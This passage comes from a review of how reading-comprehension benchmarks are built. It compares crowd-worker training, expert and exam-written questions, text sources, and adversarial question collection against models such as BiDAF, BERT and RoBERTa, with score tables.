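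Comparing the same writers' early and late questions would also help. The trial's data repository, *crowdsourcing protocol comparison* (2021), includes the questions from the practice rounds, but Nangia and colleagues didn't report this comparison.

There is some weak evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues graded workers once on similar criteria, kept roughly the top half and gave no rounds of feedback. On high-agreement questions from their standard protocol, people scored 94.0% and eight models averaged 85.2%. That 8.8-point gap is close to RoBERTa's baseline gap of 8.4 points in the 2021 trial and well below its gap of 13.5 points with expert feedback. However, the selection was milder, some of the models were stronger, and the passages came from different sources.

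Research on exam writing also suggests that training can improve questions, though better questions aren't necessarily harder. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments*, a review, describes three studies at King Saud University in which teachers' questions improved after training. In one, 25 new teachers wrote questions that better distinguished stronger from weaker students after a workshop. Most such studies only compare questions before and after training, so other changes could explain the improvement. A study covering 2012 to 2015 found further gains each year but didn't account for staff turnover, so the gains could have come from a change in who wrote the questions.

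### Linguists who change the rules during collection

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) avoided most of this selection problem in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, a study of inference between sentences rather than reading comprehension. For each short text from the magazine *Slate*, crowd workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

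The researchers gave 155 workers a writing test, kept 121, and divided them into three groups with similar test results. The assignment was not quite random because three workers had declined to use a chatroom. About 30 to 37 workers in each group took part, and the researchers disqualified only two or three per group.

Each group produced about 3,500 sentence pairs a week for five weeks. The baseline group received the same instructions throughout. For the other two groups, five researchers with graduate training in linguistics studied each week's sentences and changed the rules for the next week. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

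The linguists banned words that gave away the label. To find them, they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log(P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)))

If a third of all sentences are definitely incorrect, but 60% of those containing "never" are, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.60/0.33, or 1.8. "Never" is then a useful clue for a model that hasn't read the original text. The linguists banned five to seven words per label each week. They also offered 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as using none of the text's main words or relying on background knowledge.

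Parrish and colleagues give the weekly scores in an earlier version of the paper. They come from a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and cover all the validated pairs collected up to that week:

| | Baseline | Linguists | Linguists and chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, before the linguists intervened | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| Weeks 1 to 5 | 87 | 82 | 84 |

By the end, the linguist group's pairs were 5 points harder than the baseline group's. But they were already 2 points harder in the first week, so only about 3 points of the difference developed after the linguists got involved. The same adjustment raises the effect in the chatroom group from 3 points to about 5. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the five-week scores include the first week's pairs.

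The baseline pairs became easier, which explains part of the difference. The link between particular words and labels strengthened each week in the baseline group and weakened in the other two. Baseline workers seem to have settled into patterns that a model could use, and the linguists' rules interrupted this. In a partial-input test, where a model was given only the worker's sentence, accuracy also rose less in the groups with linguists, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

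As in the 2021 trial, annotators agreed less on the harder data. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 at baseline, 0.66 with linguists, and 0.64 with linguists and the chatroom. There is no human score to compare with the model's, so less certain labels could account for some of the 3 to 5 point difference.

The chatroom had no measurable benefit. Only about half the workers in the chatroom group used it, despite bonuses for taking part, and it nearly doubled the linguists' workload. With the linguists' time valued at $40 an hour, each pair cost about 38 cents at baseline, 50 cents with linguists, and 60 cents with both linguists and the chatroom.

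Parrish and colleagues' experiment provides more evidence about changing the rules than about teaching people to write. Its result resembles the one in OCNLI, where limiting negative words also made the data harder. Workers attempted the optional challenges in only 21% to 29% of cases, and more than half said they would have attempted more for higher pay, so a larger bonus might have increased the effect.

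Neither experiment found that harder data was better for training. In the 2021 trial, RoBERTa's accuracy on one protocol's questions was about the same no matter which of the other protocols it had trained on. In Parrish and colleagues' study, training on the linguists' data didn't improve accuracy on other inference datasets, except on some tests of the weaknesses the linguists had targeted.

### Later studies

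A later study, *Models in the Loop* (2021), randomly assigned question writers to different AI writing aids but didn't test the effects of training or expert feedback.

In *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation*, Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) used a program instead of an expert to give writers feedback. As people wrote sentences for an inference task, coloured signals flagged repeated phrases, words that gave away the label and overlap with the original text. The 23 writers, mostly students and software staff, used every version of the tool in random order, so differences in who used each version can't explain the results.

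The signals lowered BERT's performance by 20.7% and GPT-3's by 12.9%. The largest drops, 31.3% for BERT and 15.0% for GPT-3, came after reviewers also altered the sentences with a program designed to fool models. Each version of the tool produced only 69 sentences, so one answer changes accuracy by 1.4 points. The model scores also can't show whether the sentences were harder or just had less reliable labels.

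*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators at IBM for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations in which a language model answered questions using retrieved passages, and they corrected its answers when necessary. Seven internal annotators could talk directly to the researchers, while 40 external ones received feedback through an intermediary.

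In the pilot, both groups' questions were too easy. The researchers asked for harder ones, gave examples and added hints to the software. The share of answers that annotators had to edit then rose from about 41% to 92% in the internal group and from about 28% to 71% in the external group. The internal group's conversations were also longer and used more than twice as many different passages.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the internal group's better work to closer feedback. But the share of edited answers rose by similar amounts in both groups, 51 and 43 points, so direct contact may have mattered less than the feedback itself. The internal annotators also had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the external ones worked faster and earned a fixed amount per accepted conversation. The number of edits is an imperfect measure of difficulty because annotators who know that researchers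 want edits may change answers that were already good enough.

Some current benchmarks require training. *Xpertbench* (2026), which tests models on professional tasks rather than reading comprehension, trains every expert to write realistic, open-ended tasks instead of exam questions. Because it keeps only tasks that are difficult for current models and has no untrained group for comparison, its scores can't show how much the training adds to the difficulty.

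## Are questions written by teachers and domain experts harder, or only their texts?

Researchers can take questions from people who write them professionally instead of training crowd workers. Exams are the cheapest source, because teachers and testing organisations have already written the questions for their own purposes. These questions are often harder than crowd workers' questions, but they also come with different texts, so the added difficulty could come from the questions or the texts.

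### School exams

For *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18 from three free websites. They started with about 520,000 questions. After removing duplicate passages, questions without exactly four options, and anything that depended on an image or table, they had 97,687 questions about 27,933 passages.

Crowd workers then labelled the reasoning needed for a sample of 500 questions. About 59% required an inference from one or more sentences, whereas Trischler and colleagues found that a fifth did in SQuAD and a third in NewsQA. Matching words was enough for only 16%. The two sets of labellers may have used slightly different standards, but that probably explains only a little of the difference from SQuAD.

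RACE's passages are for learners of English, so their vocabulary and grammar are simpler than those of news or Wikipedia articles, and difficult language doesn't explain why RACE is hard. The passages are longer than SQuAD's paragraphs, though, at about 17 sentences instead of five. The multiple-choice format also lets teachers ask for the best title or the author's attitude.

When RACE appeared, crowd workers answered 73.3% of the questions correctly and the best model 44.1%. The crowd workers found the high-school questions much harder, scoring 69.4% on them and 85.1% on the middle-school ones. The two neural models scored about 44% on both.

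Much of that difference for people may come from faulty questions. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, asked three crowd workers to judge each of 648 RACE questions. All three agreed that 8.0% of the middle-school questions and 22.5% of the high-school ones had no single correct answer. The researchers estimated from these judgments that a perfect reader would score about 94.7% on the middle-school questions and 86.4% on the high-school ones. Twelve university students who took the test in a lab scored 90.7% and 82.2%. The gap between the two levels was 8.5 points for the students and 8.3 for the estimated ceilings, so the high-school questions may have been hardly any harder once faulty questions are set aside.

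Lai and colleagues judged 94.5% of RACE's questions valid, while Berzak and colleagues put the overall ceiling at 88.8%. The lab students' overall score of 84.7% fits the lower estimate better.

### What an audit of RACE found

In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked every question in RACE's high-school test set. One of them, who had taught English as a foreign language, did most of the labelling. Only 200 of the 3,424 questions had no problem in the passage, question or options.

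These problems are less serious than they sound. For 63% of the questions, the only problems were in the passage, most commonly missing or extra spaces. More than half of those questions had a passage problem that the researchers class as severe, but this class includes ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes that most readers can work around. Overlapping options, which affected 283 questions (about 8%), are more worrying because two options may be right.

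The researchers also rated the difficulty of 1,181 questions, after leaving out those with severe problems. They used a scheme adapted from research on reading tests, with points for nine features. For example, a question scores more if it asks for something abstract, such as a reason, rather than a person or place, or if its wording is far from the passage's. Questions that needed no arithmetic could score up to 24 points, and the average was 13.1.

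In 40% of these questions, the reader has to make one inference to connect the question to the passage and another to connect the passage to the answer. Fewer than 9% can be answered by matching exact words or synonyms. The ratings don't depend on anyone's answers, so they don't measure how many people or models would get a question right. But they support Lai and colleagues' finding that few RACE questions can be solved by matching words.

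### Admissions tests

In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took 6,138 questions from the LSAT and GMAT, the admissions tests for law and business schools, and from practice exams. They randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four options.

ReClor's passages average only 74 words. In one, drivers who choose to use headlights at all times have fewer collisions, yet laws that make headlights compulsory don't reduce collisions. The question asks what would explain this, and the answer is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to. The passage doesn't contain this answer, so a reader can't find it by searching the text.

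Ten graduate students answered ten ReClor questions each and averaged 63%. RoBERTa scored 55.6% after training on ReClor alone, and 65.1% when trained on RACE first. With only 100 human answers, the margin of error is about ten points, so the scores are too close to show whether people or the model did better. People who had prepared for the exams would probably have scored higher. Yu and colleagues set the ceiling at 100%, on the grounds that the exams exclude ambiguous questions.

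The options in professionally written questions still contained clues to the answer. Five models given only the four options chose the right one about 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Correct options were slightly longer than wrong ones (23.1 words versus 21.8), and some words were more common in correct options.

To identify the guessable questions, the researchers trained each model four times from different random starting points. They called a question easy if any model got it right all four times from the options alone. Of the 1,000 test questions, 440 were easy by this definition. The researchers argue that pure guessing would rarely succeed four times in a row (0.25⁴, or 0.4%). But models trained on the same data tend to pick the same option each time, and that option is sometimes right by luck. The easy set therefore probably includes some questions whose options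 contain no real clue.

RoBERTa, when given the full input, scored 75.5% on ReClor's easy set and 40.0% on the rest. The graduate students scored 57.1% on the easy set and 67.2% on the rest. Their sample was small, but they clearly didn't benefit from the same clues. ReClor is still used, for example in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

### Options tied to the text

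Berzak and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, OneStopQA, partly to make guessing harder. It has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from articles in the Guardian, a British newspaper. Their rules, called STARC (Structured Annotations for Reading Comprehension), give each of the four options a fixed relationship to the paragraph:

- A is the correct answer. The evidence for it is in a marked part of the paragraph, which the option usually doesn't copy.
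- B is a plausible misreading of the same part.
- C refers to a different marked part that doesn't answer the question.
- D sounds plausible but has no support in the paragraph.

For example, one paragraph describes how Bolivia gained an exemption from a 1961 drugs convention so that its indigenous people could chew coca leaves. The question asks for the convention's purpose. The correct option is to regulate international drugs policy. The wrong options include B, to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew coca, and D, to negotiate the extradition of drug traffickers.

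The questions went through several rounds of revision. In a pilot, 32 crowd workers answered each question before and after reading the paragraph. The researchers then reviewed questions that more than 60% of workers guessed correctly without reading the paragraph, and those that more than 95% answered correctly after reading it.

The table gives percentages for RACE and OneStopQA.

| | RACE | OneStopQA |
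|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without the passage | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| Crowd workers without the passage | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| RoBERTa with the passage | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Crowd workers with the passage | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Students in a lab with the passage | 84.7 | 95.3 |
| Questions that all three judges said had no single correct answer | 18.3 | 3.4 |

RoBERTa scored higher on OneStopQA than on RACE, but it also had more room to improve on OneStopQA, where it trailed the lab students by 9.3 points, compared with 1.8 on RACE.

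People and RoBERTa seem to guess in different ways. Both guessed correctly on 18% of RACE questions and 12% of OneStopQA questions. Multiplying their separate success rates gives almost the same figures, as would happen if their guesses were unrelated. RoBERTa had trained on similar questions, so it could learn patterns that a person wouldn't notice in a few examples.

Exam questions don't appear to be harder to guess than crowd workers' questions. With the passage hidden, RoBERTa scored 47.1% on RACE and 45.8% on ReClor, compared with 41.9% on the baseline questions in Nangia and colleagues' trial. The models had different training, so a gap of a few points means little. OneStopQA's questions were harder to guess, probably because of its rules and pilot.

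With the question hidden, RoBERTa scored 68.8% on OneStopQA, which was built with STARC, and 60.8% on RACE. STARC has this weakness because the correct answer always follows from the paragraph, so a model can often find it by picking the option that the paragraph supports best.

OneStopQA also allows a direct test of whether harder wording in the text makes a question harder. Each paragraph has three versions, the original and two that professional editors simplified, all with the same questions. According to a standard readability formula, the original requires about ten years of schooling and the simplest version about seven. RoBERTa scored 86.4% with the original and 86.0% with the simplest version. On the same two versions, crowd workers scored 79.7% and 81.7%, and the lab students 94.4% and 96.3%.

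Simpler wording raised people's scores by about 2 points but didn't help the model. The effect might have been a little larger without the pilot, because the researchers also flagged questions whose results differed by more than 30 points between versions.

### Questions from specialists

Specialists can ask questions that few crowd workers would think of. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark QASPER, whose questions and answers came from graduate students and freelancers who regularly read papers on language processing. Twenty-five of them wrote 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers, seeing only each paper's title and abstract and asking for information they expected to find in the rest. A different group of 51 specialists found the answers. The researchers paid about $25 an hour instead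 of a fixed amount per question, so the specialists gained nothing by rushing.

People scored 60.9 F1 on QASPER, and the best model was at least 27 points behind. Dasigi and colleagues treat the human score as a lower bound. Extractive and free-text answers average about 15 words, so two correct answers can easily differ. In a sample of 100 questions, 76% of the answers were correct, but 98% of the questions had at least one correct answer.

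The evidence is also hard to find. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that a standard word-matching search ranked a correct paragraph first for only 22.7% of the QASPER questions it tested. However, the crowd workers who wrote NewsQA questions without reading the article also used few of its words, so hiding the text may matter as much as the writers' expertise. Expertise shows more clearly in the content of the QASPER questions. About two thirds of a sample applied only to the particular paper, and many used technical terms from the abstract.

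PrivacyQA, the legal benchmark described earlier, can't show whether experts write harder questions, because its experts only marked the answers.

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 questions, 33 of them on legal documents. The team recruited 97 writers who had or were studying for a degree from a top university, and chose 24 of them as reviewers. The writers uploaded documents they had read, such as textbooks, novels and financial reports, and wrote four-option questions about them. Half of the documents exceed 54,000 words.

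Each question had to pass two checks. If three fast language models all answered it correctly, the writer had to make it harder. Otherwise, a reviewer tried to answer it and could use a search tool. Reviewers sent back any question they answered correctly within three minutes, as well as questions with wrong answers or other faults. After five failed revisions, the researchers dropped the question.

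Writers earned 100 yuan (about $14) for each accepted question and nothing for rejected ones, with up to 50 yuan more for long documents. They earned another 50 yuan if at least two of the three models failed and the reviewer couldn't solve the question within ten minutes.

Reviewers answered 53.7% of the final questions correctly. They could give up after 15 minutes, but reading 54,000 words at 250 words a minute takes about three and a half hours. The human score therefore mostly measures how well people can search a long document in a hurry. On questions about several academic papers, reviewers scored 22%, worse than random guessing, presumably because many replied that they didn't know.

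The best model that answered directly scored 50.1%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored 57.7%. These results are from December 2024, and the leading models are now much stronger.

The legal questions don't stand out as especially hard, though the samples are tiny. Reviewers scored 53% on the 19 questions about one document and 64% on the 14 about several, but the single-document questions took them longer than any other category, with a median of 13.1 minutes. Bai and colleagues told writers to avoid questions that required much specialist knowledge, so the benchmark tests reading across a long text more than expertise.

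### Why these benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the writer

The four benchmarks from teachers, exam writers and specialists differ in almost everything else:

| Benchmark | Writers | Text | Purpose of the questions | People | Best model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Schoolteachers | Passages of about 320 words | Test language learners | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| ReClor | Exam writers | Arguments of about 74 words | Select applicants | 63.0% | 65.1% |
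| QASPER | Language-processing specialists | Whole research papers | Find information | 60.9 F1 | 34 F1 at most |
| LongBench v2 | University students and graduates | Documents with a median of 54,000 words | Challenge models | 53.7% | 57.7% |

A low score on QASPER could come from the length of the papers, the strictness of F1 scoring or the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty also depends on why a question was written. An exam has to separate strong candidates from weak ones, so its writers have a reason to make some questions hard. A researcher who wants to know which dataset a paper used has no such reason, and the question may be hard only because the answer is deep in the paper.

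The last column also can't be used to rank difficulty, because the benchmarks were released in different years. The best model scored 44.1% on RACE in 2017, and RoBERTa scored 82.9% on it three years later. A benchmark released in 2024 was tested on far stronger models from the start.

### Crowd workers' questions about exam passages

A better comparison uses the same texts with different question writers. The 2022 study by Sugawara and colleagues makes this possible, because crowd workers wrote new questions about passages from RACE and ReClor. To qualify for the writing test, they had to answer at least four out of five ReClor questions correctly. Only 259 of 1,050 applicants did, so the writers were unusually good readers.

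| Passages | Question writers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Teachers | 84.7% | UnifiedQA 72.3%, DeBERTa 86.8% |
| RACE | Crowd workers | 91.2% | UnifiedQA 70.4%, DeBERTa 85.0% |
| ReClor | Exam writers | 63.0% | RoBERTa 65.1% |
| ReClor | Crowd workers | 94.1% | Average of eight models 80.6% |

On RACE passages, the crowd workers' questions were about as hard for models as the teachers' questions, but both models had trained on RACE, which gave them practice with teachers' questions. They may also have seen the passages, which Sugawara and colleagues took from RACE's training set. The human scores are harder to compare because the crowd score is a majority vote of three people on validated questions, while the lab students answered individually and faced some faulty questions.

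On ReClor passages, the exam writers' questions were much harder. RoBERTa scored 65.1% on them even after training on other ReClor questions, while eight models without that training averaged 80.6% on the crowd workers' questions. Four of the eight were versions of RoBERTa and four were versions of DeBERTa, a stronger model, but DeBERTa's advantage is unlikely to explain all of the 15-point difference. People also scored 31 points lower on the exam writers' questions, partly because everyone who answered the crowd workers' questions had been selected for passing the ReClor test.

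The difference in difficulty seems to come mainly from the type of question. ReClor's exam questions often ask the reader to find a flaw in an argument, an assumption behind it, or a fact that would weaken it. One crowd worker asked which economic argument the passage gave for a national system of transport to trauma centres, and a careful reader can answer that from the text. Some workers wrote exam-style questions, but they weren't required to.

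Expert writers can make questions harder without using a harder text, at least when the exam demands a particular kind of reasoning. Teachers' ordinary comprehension questions were not clearly harder than those of carefully selected crowd workers. However, Sugawara and colleagues did not design their study to compare these groups, and a proper test would give both the same passages and instructions.

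### Seven kinds of text under one protocol

Sugawara and colleagues studied how the text affects difficulty when the protocol stays the same. They collected 4,340 multiple-choice questions, 620 for each of seven sources. The sources were the RACE and ReClor passages, children's stories from MCTest, fiction from Project Gutenberg, articles from the magazine *Slate*, and two sets of Wikipedia articles, one on science and one on the arts. Workers received passages at random from all seven.

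The researchers also randomly assigned each worker to a standard or an adversarial version of the task. In the adversarial version, workers tried to write questions that UnifiedQA would get wrong and earned a $1 bonus if they succeeded. They could submit the question anyway after three failed attempts.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between humans and the average of the eight models on high-agreement questions. UnifiedQA isn't one of the eight.

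| Source | Standard | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 13.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| RACE | 10.8 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia science | 8.5 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| ReClor | 12.5 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Gutenberg | 9.4 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia arts | 3.4 | 19.7 | 11.2 |
| *Slate* | 3.8 | 19.1 | 11.0 |
| All sources | 8.8 | 21.5 | 14.9 |

The stories for young children produced the largest gap. To measure how hard the texts were to read, Sugawara and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

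grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word gets a readability grade of 9.9, or roughly tenth grade. Across all valid questions, the correlation between this grade and the human–model gap was −0.08. Readability therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the gap, and harder texts had slightly smaller gaps. The correlations for passage length (0.01) and word frequency (0.02) were closer to zero.

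The gap between human and model accuracy still ranged from 11.0 to 21.1 points across sources, so the source could matter even if readability doesn't. Part of this range is probably chance, especially in the standard version, where each source had only about 200 to 225 high-agreement questions. Another part comes from people's mistakes, which can shrink the gap even if the questions are no easier for a model. On high-agreement questions, human accuracy fell from 95.8% on the children's stories to 90.3% on the Gutenberg fiction, while the models' average rose from 74.7% to 78.4%.

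The types of questions also varied with the source. The researchers labelled 980 questions by type and found that numerical, logical, and spatial or temporal questions were more common among the hard ones. Children's stories tended to produce numerical questions, which may help explain their large gap, while technical arguments such as ReClor's produced more logical ones. Current models calculate much better than those of 2022, so the sources might rank differently today.

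The adversarial rule, under which workers tried to fool UnifiedQA, had a larger effect than most changes of source. It more than doubled the overall gap between human and model accuracy, mainly because the models' average fell by 14.7 points, while human accuracy fell by only 2. UnifiedQA's own score fell far more than the other models' scores, from 75.9% to 29.0%, so some of the difficulty was specific to that model.

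With the question hidden, DeBERTa also scored lower on the adversarial questions (54.0%) than on the standard ones (74.6%), so answering them depended more on reading the question. But the adversarial questions were less varied, with more generic questions and more that asked for a number. They were also somewhat less reliable, since 88.7% passed validation, compared with 92.0% of the standard questions.

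### Why changing the source lowered SQuAD models' scores

Miller and colleagues also held the protocol fixed, but found that the text had a much larger effect on model scores. Models built for SQuAD did about as well on new Wikipedia articles but lost up to 17.4 F1 points on other sources, with the largest drops on Reddit posts and product reviews. Sugawara and colleagues asked a different question, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

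A product review is easy for most people to read but unfamiliar to a model trained for the task on Wikipedia. In Miller and colleagues' study, people's scores fell by 3.0 points on product reviews and 2.7 on new Wikipedia articles, so there is little sign that they found the reviews harder.

The models' training fits this explanation fairly well. Sugawara and colleagues' eight models were trained on RACE, which includes stories, news, advertisements and biographies. The team's seven text sources are also all edited prose, so their closest match in the SQuAD study is the New York Times, where models lost only 3.8 points.

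Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on five datasets in addition to SQuAD. The best one beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and product reviews, but many of the others were no more robust than the SQuAD-only models.

Stronger models also lost fewer points on unfamiliar sources. On product reviews, an older model called BiDAF lost 21.0 points and a version of XLNet lost 9.2, though both had trained on SQuAD. The difficulty of an unfamiliar source therefore depends partly on the model, and current models, which have trained on far more informal text, would probably lose even less.

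The reasoning that the questions required explains little of the drop in scores. In hand-labelled samples, 16.7% of questions about news and the same share about product reviews required reasoning across several sentences, compared with 8.9% in SQuAD. Yet models' scores fell more than four times as much on the reviews as on the news. Questions about Reddit posts and reviews required more world knowledge to match different wordings, but when Miller and colleagues adjusted for the mix of reasoning types, differences in that mix explained almost none of the drop.

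The answer format may have added to the effect. In a span benchmark, a model has to choose exactly where an answer begins and ends, and unfamiliar writing could make this harder. In a multiple-choice test, it only has to recognise the right option. One version of XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 on the New York Times questions but about 40 points of exact match, so it must often have found the right words but chosen the wrong boundaries. Miller and colleagues couldn't explain this with differences in punctuation or special characters, and similar models didn't have the problem.

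The studies also measured difficulty differently. Miller and colleagues compared average scores between sources, while Sugawara and colleagues mainly tested whether the human–model gap correlated with features such as sentence length. A source can be hard for a model without having long sentences or rare words, and that difficulty would not show up in the correlation. Multiple-choice questions about product reviews would help separate the effects of format and familiarity, but neither group collected any.

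## What happens when writers are told to fool a model?

In Sugawara and colleagues' study of seven text sources, paying workers to fool a model widened the human–model gap more than most changes of text source did. This approach, called adversarial collection, accepts or rewards a question only if a chosen model, the target model, answers it wrongly. Writers find out within seconds whether a question fools the model, so they no longer have to guess what is hard for it.

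### How a question is accepted

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used a typical version of the protocol with SQuAD's paragraphs:

1. A crowd worker reads a paragraph, types a question and highlights the answer.
2. The target model receives the paragraph and the question and returns its own answer.
3. A program calculates token F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again.
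4. Otherwise the worker wins and the protocol keeps the question.
5. For the development and test sets, at least three other crowd workers answer the question. The researchers drop it if none of them gives a matching answer.

The 40% threshold allows for small differences in wording. If the worker marks "New York" and the model returns "New York City", F1 is 0.80 and the model's answer counts as correct. But a good answer can fall below the threshold. If the worker marks a single word and the model returns it with four extra words, F1 is 0.33. The validators check the worker's answer but don't check whether the model's answer was also acceptable.

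Workers earned $2 for each paragraph, for which they wrote up to five questions that beat the model. An average paragraph took 9.2 minutes with the weakest target model and 12.0 minutes with a stronger one, so pay fell from about $13 an hour to $10. Because a better target model slows the work, workers earn less per hour unless the researchers raise the rate.

Other protocols accept every question but pay a bonus for those that fool the model, or let workers submit a question after several failed attempts to fool it. In a related method, adversarial filtering, researchers run the model on the finished questions and delete those it answers correctly. The writers never see the model.

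### DROP's instructions and filter

DROP, the benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic, gave crowd workers both detailed instructions and a model to fool. Dua and colleagues first searched Wikipedia for passages that made complex questions easy to ask, and chose summaries of American football games, history articles and other passages with at least 20 numbers. The instructions included sample questions of five kinds: addition and subtraction, finding a minimum or maximum, counting, selecting one of several things, and comparing. BiDAF, a model from 2017, answered the questions as workers wrote them, and workers could submit only those it got wrong.

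One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. A worker asked how many dollars above the estimate it sold for. BiDAF incorrectly answered "$16.3 million", so the worker could submit the question.

In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% required subtraction, 19.4% selection, 18.2% comparison, 16.5% counting, 11.7% addition, and 11.7% sorting. Some required more than one of these. Answering a question required an average of 2.2 separate pieces of the passage.

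The first scores were very low:

| | F1 on DROP's test set |
|---|---|
| Question only | 8.6 |
| BiDAF, after training on DROP | 27.5 |
| BERT | 32.7 |
| Dua and colleagues' own model | 47.0 |
| People | 96.4 |

The human score comes from the researchers themselves, who answered 560 of the test questions. They knew the task very well, so crowd workers would probably have scored lower. Still, their advantage is far too small to explain a gap of almost 50 points.

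The BiDAF filter probably contributed less to the difficulty than the instructions did. BiDAF can only copy words from the passage, so the filter would have accepted nearly any question whose answer has to be calculated, even if the arithmetic was trivial. BERT has the same limitation, which may also be why it scored only 5 points higher than BiDAF here, though it was much stronger than BiDAF on SQuAD.

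### Three target models of increasing strength

Bartolo and colleagues' experiment shows the target model's effect more clearly, because they changed only the model and kept the rest of the protocol the same. They collected 12,000 questions against each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. Of the 1,386 crowd workers who completed the training task, 752 qualified.

Workers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. RoBERTa had scored 93.6 F1 on SQuAD's development questions, so its failures here show that SQuAD had exposed few of its weaknesses.

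The scores below come from new copies of each model that the researchers trained on SQuAD. The "BiDAF set" contains the questions that workers wrote to fool BiDAF, and the other sets are named the same way.

| | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in words | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Longest run of words shared by question and passage | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
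| Questions with an answer that another person matched | – | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| Human F1 | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| BiDAF F1 | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT F1 | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa F1 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

Questions written against a stronger model were harder for nearly everyone. From the BiDAF set to the RoBERTa set, RoBERTa's score fell by 38 points and BERT's by 32, but the human score fell by only 5. The human scores are somewhat inflated because they exclude questions on which no validator matched the writer, and the RoBERTa set had more of these, but models still clearly lost far more than people did.

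Longer answers can't explain the drop, because an extra word costs slightly less F1 on a longer answer.

The questions changed a great deal. For 57% of a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question, compared with only 8% in the BiDAF set. Workers paraphrased more and asked more questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference, and both increased with the strength of the target model. They also asked fewer questions whose answers were dates, names or numbers, probably because the models were good at finding these.

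Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, each target model got no exact matches on the questions in its own set. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same models on the same data from different random starting points, the retrained copies got exact matches on between 12% and 19% of the test questions, so a question that fools a model once may do so partly by chance.

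### Training on adversarial questions

If adversarial questions test the same skill as ordinary ones, training on them should also help a model answer ordinary questions. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The last three columns show each trained model's F1 on the RoBERTa set and on the parts of Natural Questions and DROP that have span answers.

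| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

Questions written to fool the old BiDAF model were surprisingly useful as training data. Training RoBERTa on them lowered its score on SQuAD by less than 3 points and raised its score on Natural Questions by 4. On questions written to fool RoBERTa itself, this training helped almost as much as training on questions of that same kind. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty is general rather than specific to the target model. But training on questions written against stronger models led to lower scores on ordinary questions, so those questions seem to be further from what people normally ask. Adding the whole SQuAD training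 set eliminated the loss on SQuAD.

One weakness of comparing this experiment's questions with ordinary SQuAD questions is that different workers had written the SQuAD questions several years earlier. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowd workers to one of three groups. The first tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model.

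All three groups wrote five questions for each passage, which was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers earned 75 cents per passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay if every question succeeded. The study involved 741 question writers and more than 150,000 questions, and cost about $50,000.

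For each passage, the researchers counted the questions that had fooled the model. They put these in one set, then drew the same number at random from all the adversarial group's questions and from the ordinary group's. This design separates the effect of asking people to fool a model from that of keeping only their successes. The table shows F1 for the BERT experiment:

| | Ordinary questions | Random sample from the adversarial group | Only questions that fooled BERT |
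|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as used in collection | 49.1 | 45.2 | 17.1 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary questions | 88.9 | 83.6 | 65.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the random adversarial sample | 87.8 | 85.3 | 69.8 |

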